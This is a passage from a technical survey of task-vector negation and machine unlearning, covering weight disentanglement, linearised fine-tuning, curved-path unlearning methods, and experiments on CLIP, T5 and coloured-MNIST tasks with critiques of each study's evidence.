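The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Fine-tuning on traffic signs lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by 31 points and fine-tuning on house numbers lowered it by 18, while fine-tuning on the other six tasks lowered it by 1.4 on average. If negation is similarly uneven, a few of the edits caused most of the damage.

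Park and Cho swept λ most finely for the last-layer edit, going up to λ = 4. They first record how fine-tuning changed the similarity between a set of sample images and the texts naming the classes. They then solve for a matrix A that reproduces this change when it multiplies a model's image representation v. Negation replaces v with (I − λA)v, where I is the identity matrix, and in most of the models I − λA can be multiplied into the last layer. The recorded similarities don't depend on any model's weights, so they can come from a different model than the one being edited.

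With another model as the source, this edit was selective up to about λ = 1. Between λ = 1 and 1.5, accuracy fell another 6.0 points on the target task, 5.9 on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on ImageNet. Between λ = 2 and 4, target accuracy fell from 15.4% to 7.3% while ImageNet accuracy fell from 47.0% to 21.6%. Park and Cho point out that their calculation of A does nothing to protect other tasks, and they recommend the smallest λ that produces enough forgetting. The limit of λ = 1 doesn't apply to ordinary subtraction, which lost its selectivity on CIFAR-100 at a smaller λ.

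This edit nearly meets the first condition by construction, because the representation changes in exact proportion to λ, apart from a final step that rescales it to a fixed length. The edit still stopped being selective, so a linear response in the outputs isn't enough unless results on the control tasks also stay flat.

Which edit looks better also depends on the control task. At λ = 1, with the same model as source, subtraction removed about 19 points from the target task for each point lost on ImageNet, compared with about 9 for the last-layer edit. For each point lost on CIFAR-100, subtraction removed about 2 points from the target task and the last-layer edit removed about 14.

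### Why the models need a common starting point

A task vector is a list of changes to particular weights, and it is meaningful only for a model in which those weights do the same jobs. Corresponding weights don't do the same jobs in networks trained from different random weights, even if the networks have the same architecture. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the order of the weights but not the network's outputs. Two separately trained networks may therefore have learned similar things in different units, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* reports that reordering one network's units to match the other's can significantly lower the barrier between them.

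Park and Cho tested whether negation works across separately pre-trained models. They took three CLIP-type models with the same architecture and subtracted one model's task vector from another model's weights. At λ = 1, average accuracy on the target task and on both controls changed by at most 0.02 points, so the subtraction did not remove the skill or do any harm.

They also tried GradFix, a method that keeps only those entries of the foreign vector that agree with the edited model's own gradients on some labelled examples. At λ = 1, this removed 35 points from the target task, but also 16 from CIFAR-100 and less than 1 from ImageNet. Ordinary subtraction gives much the same pattern. Filtering with the edited model's gradients made the foreign vector useful, which suggests that the information about where to move has to come from that model or a closely related one.

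A shared starting point doesn't make the direction unique. When Park and Cho fine-tuned the same model on the same task with different random seeds, the weight changes had cosine similarities of only 0.14 to 0.24. Yet these changes affected the similarities between images and class texts in nearly identical ways, with cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. Many directions in weight space can teach a model the same task, but these measurements don't show whether subtracting them does equal damage.

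Measuring τ from an early checkpoint θ_0 meets the requirement, because θ_full, the model being edited, was trained from θ_0. But the edited models lie on a line that starts at θ_full and runs parallel to the line through θ_0 and its fine-tuned copy. Even perfect connectivity between θ_0 and the fine-tuned copy would give no information about the loss on this parallel line.

### Paths between original, unlearned and retrained models

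In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) studied the lines and curves between models unlearned with optimisation-based methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU. They did not test negation, but their results are relevant to what a straight path can do. They used both language models and classifiers, and tested 16 points along each path. They counted a path as connected only if performance on the retain set stayed high along it and the forget set stayed forgotten. The curved paths were quadratic, with a middle point trained to keep the path good.

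They found the following connections:

- Two runs of the same method with different random seeds were usually connected. On TOFU, a benchmark built from invented authors, gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO had nearly smooth paths along both the straight line and the curve.
- On the classification datasets, two methods that train on random labels forgot less in the middle of the path, and the straight line was worse than the curve. When only one of the two runs presented its examples in a planned order, these methods were connected by a curve but not by a line.
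- Most unlearned models had no smooth straight line to the retrained model on measures of forgetting, even when both were equally useful otherwise. NPO was the exception.

Cheng and Amiri conclude from the last result that most methods produce forgetting through different internal mechanisms than retraining does. They rely on earlier work in which linearly connected models tended to use the same input features. Their inference depends on that link. If a retrained model starts from new random weights, for example, the order of its units alone could create a barrier.

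A smooth path doesn't show that unlearning succeeded either. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU sometimes gave smooth paths between two poor models. The largest barrier shrank from 18.1 with a one-billion-parameter model and a forget set of 1% to zero with an eight-billion-parameter model and a forget set of 10%, but the unlearning also got worse. As with ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a path can be flat on one measure and steep on another. On the news articles of the MUSE benchmark, RMU's memorisation scores hardly changed along the curve, while a measure of privacy leakage went from one end of its scale to the other.

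The experiment closest to negation followed the straight line from the original model to the unlearned one. Models behaved much like the original for a large part of the way, then forgot strongly near the end. They stopped reciting the text before they lost the ability to answer questions about it. A straight path from an original model to a negated one is a sweep of λ, so if negation behaved the same way, a small λ might stop a model from quoting a book without removing what it knows about the plot. In Park and Cho's image experiments, by contrast, more than half of the forgetting came in the first third of the sweep. Those experiments measured accuracy on a skill, not memory of a text, so both patterns may be right.

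### Searching for a curved path

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, use a curve to do the unlearning. Their objection to straight negation is that, to first order, it changes the output on a retained input x by −λ τ · ∇f(x), and fine-tuning on the forget set gives this product no reason to be zero. Their method, Mode Connectivity Unlearning, starts from the original model θ_o and a model θ_p that some other unlearning method has produced. It joins them with the curve

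φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_o + 2t(1 − t)θ_c + t²θ_p, with t from 0 to 1

where θ_c is a third set of weights that bends the path. Training changes only θ_c. For each batch of data the method picks a random t, builds the model φ(t), and adjusts θ_c to lower the retain-set loss minus β times the forget-set loss. A version with adaptive β sets it to zero whenever the model has already forgotten enough. A mask limits training to groups of weights that matter for the forget set and leaves out those that matter most for the retain set. At the end, the method estimates which point on the curve is best, usually one close to θ_p.

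Shi and Wang compared the results with a retrained model. In one experiment, they removed the influence of a random 10% of the training images from a convolutional network trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. "Judged unseen" is the share of forgotten images that a membership inference attack classified as not in the training data, and the average gap is the mean difference from the retrained model across the four percentages.

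| Model | Error on forget set | Retain-set accuracy | Test accuracy | Judged unseen | Average gap | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10.5% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 18.4% | 0 | 105.7 |
| Straight negation | 2.4% | 99.1% | 88.5% | 4.1% | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Curve ending at the negated model | 8.1% | 98.0% | 87.7% | 11.5% | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Gradient difference | 7.0% | 98.6% | 89.3% | 11.7% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
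| Curve ending at the gradient-difference model | 10.3% | 98.7% | 89.1% | 16.5% | 1.0 | 6.8 |

The curve roughly halved negation's gap, but the search for it also trained on half of the retain set, while straight negation used only the forget set. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the curve. The search reached a gap of 3.3 to 3.5 whether the curve ended at the negated model, at a model from gradient ascent or at one that had only trained further on the retain set. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than from the negated model. Gradient difference, which also uses both sets, did slightly better in about half the time without a curve.

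Some evidence suggests that the curve itself helps. Shi and Wang looked for the best checkpoint in a random-label run that had forgotten too much. That checkpoint had an average accuracy gap of 1.04, compared with 0.43 for the best model on the curve.

They also searched the straight lines from the original model to each of three unlearned ones, and the endpoint was always the best model. They attribute this to loss barriers on the lines. All three endpoints had forgotten too little, so a simpler explanation is that points nearer the original model had forgotten even less, which would be expected with or without a barrier. Any better models would have been past the endpoint, at t > 1.

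Straight negation gave very uneven results when used to forget a whole class. With a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes, it raised the error on the forgotten class to 98% and lowered accuracy on the rest by less than a point. With the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the error reached only 25%, and retain-set accuracy dropped by 7 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of 200 classes, another convolutional network kept nearly all its accuracy on the class it was supposed to forget. Shi and Wang tried many values of λ and found that negation removed either too little or too much. Their curve method raised the error on the forgotten class to 100% in all three cases and kept retain-set accuracy within half a point of the retrained model's.

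Shi and Wang blame the failures on a lack of weight disentanglement. The choice of reference checkpoint probably contributed too, because they measured τ from the original model, which had already trained on the forget set. The convolutional networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so fine-tuning could add little. The transformer classified only about 92% of its training images correctly, which left more room for a useful vector. But it had also been pre-trained on other data, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

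## Linearised image models: when one task can be removed alone

Shi and Wang attributed the failures of straight negation to a lack of weight disentanglement, meaning that a task's vector also changes outputs outside that task. A model with two weights is enough to show when a removal affects only its target and when it also affects other outputs.

### A model with two weights

Let the output be f(x; w) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 and the initial weights be (2, 1). The forget input (1, 0) and the retain input (0.6, 0.8) both give an output of 2. The model is then fine-tuned on the forget input to raise its output to 3. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on that output. Only the first weight affects it, so the weights move to (3, 1) and the task vector is τ = (1, 0).

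Subtracting τ from the original weights gives (1, 1). The output on the forget input falls from 2 to 1, as intended, but the output on the retain input also falls, from 2.0 to 1.4. If the retain input is (0, 1) instead, its output stays at 1.

A clean removal is still possible when the inputs overlap. The vector (1, −0.75) also raises the forget output by 1, but it doesn't change the output for (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting it gives the weights (1, 1.75), with outputs of 1 and 2.0. Gradient descent on the forget input alone can't produce this vector, because the second weight doesn't affect the forget output. Training has to use some information about the retain input as well.

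Subtracting a small enough λτ from a real network's weights changes its output by about −λ τ · ∇f(x), by the first-order formula from the discussion of straight paths, even though the network is not linear in its weights. The gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of the input x in the small model. In a classifier, the formula applies to the output for each class. To first order, negation is harmless if τ · ∇f(x) is zero for every retained input, and it causes forgetting only if this product is large for the forget inputs.

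### Whether fine-tuning stays linear

Earlier work on combining fine-tuned models had proposed that task arithmetic works because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the first-order formula holds all the way from the pre-trained model to the fine-tuned one. Outputs would then be linear in the weights, and subtracting a vector would change them by exactly as much as adding it, in the opposite direction. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this hypothesis on CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, using the eight image tasks and the training recipe from 2022.

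They fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way and then inserted the task vector into the linearised model, which replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the pre-trained weights:

f_lin(x; θ_pre + τ) = f(x; θ_pre) + τ · ∇f(x)

If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, this model would be about as accurate as the real fine-tuned one. It was clearly less accurate for all three sizes of CLIP, although the gap shrank as the models grew. The researchers suggest this is because each weight in a larger model has to change less to fit the same data.

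Task arithmetic could still use only the linear part of the response, even if accuracy on a single task needs the rest. To test this, they added all eight task vectors together in both the ordinary network and the linearised one. For ViT-B/32, the smallest model, average accuracy was 71.4% in the ordinary network and 57.1% in the linearised one. For ViT-L/14, the largest, it was 85.1% and 75.2%. Addition therefore uses the non-linear part too.

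The rejection needs a qualification for negation. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues subtracted the same vectors, the linearised models forgot more than the ordinary networks did. This difference shows that the ordinary networks still weren't behaving linearly, but their non-linear response seems to have reduced the forgetting.

How far fine-tuning departs from linearity also depends on the task. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) repeated the test in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* and found that CLIP did not learn traffic signs, handwritten digits and house numbers linearly. They suspect a mismatch between these tasks and CLIP's pre-training data. In Park and Cho's models, fine-tuning on traffic signs and on house numbers reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy the most, so tasks with strong non-linearity may also have wide side effects.

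### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic requires a different property. Suppose that several tasks have separate sets of inputs, D_1, D_2 and so on. A model is weight disentangled with respect to their task vectors if

f(x; θ_pre + Σ α_t τ_t) = g_0(x) + Σ g_t(x; α_t τ_t)

where each g_t is zero outside D_t, and g_0 is zero on the inputs of every task. For an input from task 3, only g_3 survives, so the output depends on the third vector and on no other. For an input that belongs to none of the tasks, the model gives its pre-trained output. When an engineer negates a single task, the definition reduces to

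f(x; θ_pre − λτ) = f(x; θ_pre) for every x outside the task

which means no collateral damage at all.

The definition doesn't require linearity, because g_t can depend on the weights in any way. In the model f(x; w) = w_1²x_1 + w_2x_2, changing w_1 changes the output on (1, 0) quadratically and doesn't affect the output on (0, 1), so the model is disentangled for these two inputs without being linear in its weights. Linearity doesn't guarantee disentanglement either, since the first two-weight model was exactly linear and still lost 0.6 on its retain input. Disentanglement also doesn't imply forgetting, because a model whose outputs didn't depend on τ would satisfy the definition.

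To measure how far a model falls short, the researchers use the disentanglement error for a pair of tasks:

ξ(α_1, α_2) = E_1[d(f(x; θ_pre + α_1τ_1), f(x; θ_pre + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2))] + E_2[d(f(x; θ_pre + α_2τ_2), f(x; θ_pre + α_1τ_1 + α_2τ_2))]

Here E_1 and E_2 are averages over the inputs of the two tasks, and d is 1 if the two models predict different classes and 0 if they agree. Negation is the case where α_1 = 0 and α_2 = −λ. The second average is then zero, and the error is the share of task 1's images whose predicted class changes when λτ_2 is subtracted. This nearly measures collateral damage, but it also counts wrong answers that become right.

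Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues computed this error on a grid of coefficients from −3 to 3, with 2,048 test images per task. For the ordinary ViT-B/32, the error was small in a region around the pre-trained weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. This region was larger for bigger models, which fits the 2022 finding that negation works better in them. It was larger still for linearised models.

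### Negation in linearised models

An ordinary task vector gives lower single-task accuracy in a linearised model because it comes from fine-tuning the original, nonlinear model. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned the linearised model itself to find a vector suited to it. This closed most of the accuracy gap with ordinary fine-tuning.

The negation experiments kept the 95% rule from 2022, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 a linearised model gives exactly the pre-trained outputs, so linearising alone does not reduce accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on the eight target tasks in per cent, with ImageNet accuracy in brackets.

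| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.4 (63.4) | 55.2 (68.3) | 64.4 (75.5) |
| Ordinary vector, ordinary network | 24.0 (60.7) | 19.2 (64.6) | 18.0 (72.5) |
| Ordinary vector, linearised afterwards | 14.8 (60.3) | 10.8 (64.8) | 12.1 (71.8) |
| Fine-tuned in linearised form | 10.9 (60.8) | 11.3 (64.8) | 7.9 (72.5) |

ImageNet accuracy was about the same after all three kinds of edit, so the linearised models were more selective by this measure. Most of the improvement came from linearising the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Training in linearised form added another four points for the smallest and largest models but nothing for ViT-B/16.

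Linearity may help because it makes forgetting more dependable. The usual classification loss is a convex function of the class scores. If the scores change in a straight line as the weights move along τ, the loss is also convex along that line. Subtracting λτ from the pretrained weights is then guaranteed to raise the loss on the task by at least λ times the amount fine-tuning lowered it. An ordinary network does not have this guarantee. The argument is not exact for CLIP, which rescales each image's representation to a fixed length before comparing it with the class names, but the rescaling never changes which class scores highest.

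ImageNet was the only control in these negation tests, so the results in the table don't rule out much greater harm on other datasets. Park and Cho's subtractions did far more harm on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet.

### Why some tasks come apart

In a linearised model, one can trace the side effects of a removal back to single training images. With plain gradient descent, fine-tuning builds τ as a weighted sum of the gradients ∇f(x_i) of its training images. For a model with one output, adding the vector changes the output on a new image x by

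Σ β_i k(x_i, x), where k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

and the β_i are the weights of the sum. The function k is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a training step on one image changes the output on another. In the two-weight model, k is 0.6 between (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and 0 between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If k is zero between all images of the forget task and all images outside it, negation does no damage.

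A table of kernel values is hard to read, so Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues split the kernel into eigenfunctions, which are patterns over the inputs that a linearised model can combine to represent a task. They proved that task arithmetic works if each task uses only patterns that are zero outside its own inputs. They estimated the patterns for a ViT-B/32 trained on the satellite and aerial scenes of RESISC45, using 200 images from each of RESISC45 and Cars. The patterns were much stronger on the RESISC45 images than on the Cars images, and other pairs of tasks gave similar results.

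This condition is sufficient but not always necessary, because patterns that extend beyond a task's inputs can cancel each other out outside those inputs. When the patterns can't cancel, localisation becomes necessary. The researchers give the example of untrained fully connected networks with data spread evenly around a ring. The eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, which don't vanish on any stretch of the ring, so task arithmetic is impossible.

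*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* shows that for two task vectors trained in linearised form, the dot product τ_A · τ_B is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the images of the two tasks. The vectors are therefore at right angles if the kernel is localised. They can also be at right angles without a localised kernel, because positive and negative terms in the sum can cancel. In that case, removing task A can still change the outputs on many images of task B.

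### The part that pre-training plays

To test whether disentanglement is a general feature of large networks or a result of pre-training, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues started from random weights, trained a separate copy on each of the eight tasks and added the vectors. The ViT-B/32 copies reached 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but the sum of their vectors gave only 5.5%, about the same as the 5.3% of the untrained network. Random networks also had high disentanglement error and poorly localised kernels.

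The linearised versions trained from random weights also failed, scoring 27.8% on single tasks and 3.8% after addition. Because the first-order formula is exact for them at any distance, their failure is partial evidence against the explanation that training from random weights moves the weights too far for the formula to hold. The evidence is weaker for the largest model, whose ordinary copies scored only 18.0% on their own tasks and so had little to combine. All these tests used addition, so the argument for negation relies on the disentanglement error and the kernels.

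Pre-training matters too. A ViT-B/16 trained on labelled ImageNet pictures could also do task arithmetic, but the combined model kept only 52.2% of the accuracy of its single-task versions, compared with 80.0% for the CLIP model of the same size. The two models differ in both training data and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025), which studies models with a fixed list of classes, still lists the effects of the training data and the training algorithm as open questions.

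### What linearisation costs

A linearised model has to compute τ · ∇f(x) along with the ordinary output. Automatic differentiation can do this in the same pass without storing the full gradient, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues estimate that running the model takes two to three times as long and that training takes about twice the time and memory. Two later measurements of the added training load were somewhat lower for ViT-L/14. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, linearising raised the time for one run on Cars from 158 to 281 minutes and peak memory from 42.6 to 68.0 gigabytes. Iurada and colleagues measured 34% more time per training step for ViT-L/14, but close to 90% more for ViT-B/32 and for a large text model.

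The extra computation needed to run the model is the bigger obstacle, since ordinary negation adds none. The edited model in the last two rows of the table is linearised, so it needs both the pre-trained weights and the vector every time it classifies an image. This at least doubles the computation for each request, and with many users the extra would soon exceed what was saved by not retraining.

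### Training a cleaner vector

Later methods try to train the vector so that τ · ∇f(x) is small on retained inputs. This is stricter than making τ orthogonal to the gradient of the control loss, because that gradient is an average over many inputs, and τ can be orthogonal to it while individual outputs still change. Those changes appear in the second-order term, which accounted for most of the damage to CIFAR-100 in the fit to Park and Cho's results. In a linearised model, the slope and curvature of the control loss along τ are both built from the products τ · ∇f(x), so if these are zero on every control input, the first-order and second-order damage both disappear.

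The most direct approach is to penalise the products during fine-tuning. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, add a penalty proportional to

τᵀGτ, where G is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over another task's inputs

This is the mean squared change in the other task's outputs. In the two-weight model, it would push training from (1, 0) towards (1, −0.75). Whoever owns the other task's data can compute G once and share it without sharing the data. The full G has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to store, so the method approximates each layer's part by a product of two small matrices. Porrello and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for both addition and negation. The penalty protects only tasks for which someone has supplied a G, so a developer still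 has to know which tasks to preserve.

#### Updating only insensitive weights

Iurada and colleagues use no data from other tasks. They point out that linearising a model does not confine a task's effect to its own inputs, as the example of the retain input (0.6, 0.8) shows. Their method, TaLoS, trains only the weights for which ∇f(x) is close to zero on every task, because changing a weight that barely affects any output can't do much harm.

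The method scores every weight by its sensitivity, the average squared derivative of the log-probability the model gives to a class sampled from its own predictions. It then fine-tunes only the least sensitive 1 to 10% of weights as usual and freezes the others. This works only if weights that are insensitive on one task are also insensitive on the others. To check this, the researchers used one task's data to find the least sensitive 10% of weights and set them to zero. Accuracy stayed about the same on all the tasks, for both image and text models.

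Each of these weights has little influence, but training them together can still teach the model a task, and subtracting the changes can remove it. There are millions of them, and training moves each in the direction that helps the target task, so their small effects add up on that task. On other inputs, the effects presumably point in mixed directions and partly cancel. The resulting vectors are short, and the search for λ had to extend beyond 1, up to 10 when the method trained a tenth of the weights. Most of the selected weights are in the attention layers, in the parts that determine which pieces of the input the model relates to each other.

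The gradients hardly change during this training, so the model stays close to the linear regime even though it has not been linearised. The table shows the average target accuracy, as a percentage, after negation under the 95% rule. T5 is a family of text models from Google.

| Vector | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | T5-Small | T5-Base | T5-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-trained) | 47.7 | 55.8 | 65.5 | 55.7 | 53.5 | 51.7 |
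| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.0 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 43.1 | 40.1 | 41.5 |
| Linearised fine-tuning | 11.2 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 41.4 |
| TaLoS | 11.0 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 39.6 | 38.5 | 37.2 |

On images, TaLoS scored within half a point of linearised fine-tuning, and it produces an ordinary network that runs at its usual speed. Training was also faster. A step on ViT-L/14 took 0.33 seconds, compared with 1.65 for linearised and 1.23 for ordinary fine-tuning, because TaLoS doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

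The same experiments tested four ways to trim or filter an ordinary task vector after training. On ViT-B/32, these left target accuracy between 21.9% and 25.0%, close to the 24.0% of the unmodified vector. The methods were designed for adding vectors, but the result suggests that a vector is hard to repair afterwards if training has spread its effects too widely.

#### Making the columns of an update orthogonal

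*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* starts from an ideal case in which different tasks rely on separate internal features. It proves that such a model would be weight disentangled under the first-order approximation. Real tasks share features, so the paper proposes a training penalty, called OrthoReg, to reduce the interference. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning makes to one layer's weight matrix, the penalty is

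Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

summed over the layers. It is zero when the columns of every ΔW are at right angles to each other and have length 1.

The penalty applies to the columns within one task's update, but interference depends on how that update relates to other tasks. The proof connects the two by treating the updates for two tasks as independent random draws, whose product would very probably be near zero. That assumption is doubtful for tasks that share features, where the penalty is most needed. Two tasks could even have identical updates with perfectly orthogonal columns, and the penalty would be zero for both. In practice, the vectors for different tasks did move closer to right angles, so the method has the intended effect on these eight tasks, though the proof may not explain why.

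The results for negation are mixed. The table gives average target accuracy in per cent under the 95% rule.

| Fine-tuning | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1 | 20.3 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary with OrthoReg | 18.6 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Linearised | 11.5 | 9.3 | 8.4 |
| Linearised with OrthoReg | 11.4 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Attention layers only | 19.4 | 19.2 | 24.9 |
| Attention layers only, with OrthoReg | 15.7 | 14.8 | 14.7 |

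With ordinary fine-tuning, the OrthoReg penalty made a large difference only for the smallest model. In every model, linearised fine-tuning without the penalty led to more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning with it. For addition on ViT-L/14, however, ordinary fine-tuning with OrthoReg did better, scoring 88.2% against 86.2% for linearised fine-tuning. How well a method combines tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how well it removes one.

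OrthoReg's biggest gain, ten points for the attention layers of ViT-L/14, may have little to do with cleaner vectors. Without OrthoReg, that model scored 24.9% on the targets and 76.4% on ImageNet whether it had to keep 95, 90 or 80% of its original ImageNet accuracy. The search had evidently reached its upper limit of λ = 1 well before ImageNet accuracy fell too far. A larger λ might have achieved the same forgetting without OrthoReg. OrthoReg does at least add little training time, raising it from 158 to 177 minutes on Cars.

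### What carries over to language models

The first-order formula and the definition of disentanglement apply to any network, but OrthoReg was tested only on CLIP image models. For text, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues mapped the disentanglement error of one T5 model on one pair of tasks, judging film reviews and answering science questions. They found a clear region of low error around the pre-trained weights, which is encouraging, although mapping the error does not test whether the model can forget a task.

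The T5 columns in the TaLoS table are such a test, and linearised fine-tuning had no advantage there. Iurada and colleagues conclude that language tasks are inherently harder to negate without harming the control. Their experiments can't support this, and they provide almost no evidence about collateral damage in language models. Most of the seven target tasks offer only two answers, such as whether two sentences mean the same, so guessing would score about 50% on them. The pre-trained models averaged 52 to 56%, so they had little skill to remove. The control task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, also has two answers, and the pre-trained models scored between 45 and 46% on it. A model that had lost all its skill and guessed at random would therefore have met the 95% rule.

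A study of a different kind of unlearning provides better evidence that a model's internal organisation affects collateral damage. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on the same Wikipedia text. They reserved a few units in each layer for biology. For a fraction of training that varied between models from none to all, biology articles could change only the reserved units, and the model processed a tenth of the other articles with those units switched off. The larger the fraction, the more clearly the models' internal representations of biology separated from those of other subjects.

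The researchers then made every model forget biology with three optimisation-based methods. Under two of them, RMU and a weighted form of gradient difference, the best-separated models degraded about a quarter as much on the retained text as the least separated ones, for the same rise in loss on biology text. Under the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set, the advantage was only 1.3-fold and within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues did not test negation, and separate representations are not the same as disentangled weights. Still, because they varied only how the models had been trained and kept the data and unlearning methods fixed, their results are stronger evidence than a comparison between different pre-trained models.

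Another difficulty is that the definition assumes the tasks have separate inputs. Satellite images and photographs of cars easily meet this assumption. A novel and a fan wiki about it meet it only formally. Their sentences share names, events and most of their grammar, so a training step on one will usually change the model's output on the other. The same is true of two random halves of a set of pictures of one kind of tree, which Tang and colleagues could not separate by subtraction.

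## Coloured digits: what happens when two tasks overlap

Negation is easiest when the unwanted task has little in common with the tasks to keep, as in the 2022 image experiments, where most task vectors were nearly at right angles to each other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, built pairs of tasks that overlap by a chosen amount and tried to remove one task from each pair. They also proved, for a very small transformer, which values of λ make the model fail at one task while still performing the other.

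### Three pairs of tasks

Every task asks whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Li and colleagues coloured the MNIST digits red or green and varied only how well the colour predicts the answer. In the first task, 95% of odd digits are red and 95% of even digits are green, so a model can reach 95% accuracy by answering "odd" for red and "even" for green, without using the shape at all. The second task comes in three versions:

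- In the irrelevant version, half of the odd digits and half of the even digits are red. Colour gives no information, and a model has to use the shape.
- In the aligned version, 90% of odd digits are red and 90% of even digits are green, so the colour rule from the first task still works.
- In the contradictory version, 95% of odd digits are green and 95% of even digits are red, so the same rule is nearly always wrong.

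Weight disentanglement requires each task to have its own inputs, but the inputs in these pairs overlap. A red 3 can appear in both tasks with the same correct answer, "odd", and the tasks conflict only in their colour shortcuts.

To estimate how related two tasks are, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a vision transformer on each and compared the copies' outputs on the same images. They subtracted each copy's average output from its outputs, then took the mean cosine similarity between the two copies. The similarity was 0.164 for the irrelevant pair, 0.891 for the aligned pair and −0.849 for the contradictory pair. This estimate depends on what the copies learned, which may differ from what the colours suggest. In another experiment, 85% of the odd digits were red in one task and 5% in the other. The estimate was 0.115 even though the colour rules were opposed, probably because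 the copies relied more on shape.

The edited model has the weights

θ_pre + τ_1 + λτ_2

where τ_1 and τ_2 are the two task vectors. Li and colleagues put a plus sign before λ, so subtraction means a negative λ in all their results. They tried values from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and, for unlearning, picked the one with the largest gap between the two accuracies. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that the first task's colour rule would have on the second task.

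| Second task | Best λ | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Colour rule on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.02% | 50.34% | 50% |
| Aligned | 0 | 95.20% | 90.51% | 90% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.21% | 4.97% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that negation can remove an irrelevant or contradictory task but not an aligned one. Addition, by contrast, worked better for the aligned pair than for the contradictory pair. The best sums scored 95.62% and 92.46% on the two aligned tasks, but only 79.54% and 62.52% on the two contradictory ones.

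The match between the last two columns suggests a simpler explanation for the unlearning results. Let a be a model's accuracy on images whose colour fits the first task's rule, and b its accuracy on all other images. If colour is random apart from its link to odd and even, accuracy on task 1 is 0.95a + 0.05b. Accuracy on task 2 is ra + (1 − r)b, where r is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.05 for the three versions. The gap is therefore

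(0.95 − r)(a − b)

which can't exceed 45 points for the irrelevant pair, 5 for the aligned pair and 90 for the contradictory pair. The measured gaps were 44.7, 4.7 and 89.2. In all three cases the chosen model was following the colour rule almost perfectly, and the differences between the cases come from the datasets.

The failure on aligned tasks was therefore unavoidable, because the two datasets contain nearly the same mixture of images. No unlearning method could have kept 95% accuracy on the first task while pushing accuracy on the second below about 90%. The experiment shows that subtracting a vector for reading shapes, or for the opposite colour rule, leaves the first colour rule intact. It can't show whether negation could separate two aligned skills that differ more.

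### A theorem for a one-layer transformer

The theory uses an artificial version of the same problem. Each input is a collection of tokens, the pieces that a transformer divides an image or text into, and each token is a vector of length 1. Each task has its own direction μ, which Li and colleagues call the discriminative pattern. A token can be μ, −μ or one of many irrelevant vectors at right angles to μ. The right answer is +1 if the input has more μ tokens than −μ tokens, and −1 if it has fewer.

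The correlation between two tasks is α = μ_1 · μ_2, the cosine of the angle between their patterns. Aligned tasks have α > 0, irrelevant tasks have α = 0 and contradictory tasks have α < 0.

The model has one attention layer, which replaces each token with a weighted mixture of all the tokens, followed by a small two-layer network. It trains on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), where y is the right answer and f is the output. This loss is zero only when the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

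Suppose that fine-tuning has brought the loss on each task down to about ε. The theorem then guarantees that the edited model's loss is at most about ε + |λ|β on task 1, where β is small, and at least some fixed positive amount on task 2, under any of these conditions:

- α = 0 and λ ≤ 0
- α < 0 and λ lies between about −1/α² and a value just below 0
- α is positive but at least c below 1, and 0 ≤ λ ≤ c/2

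The term |λ|β limits the first condition, since a very large subtraction eventually damages even an unrelated task.

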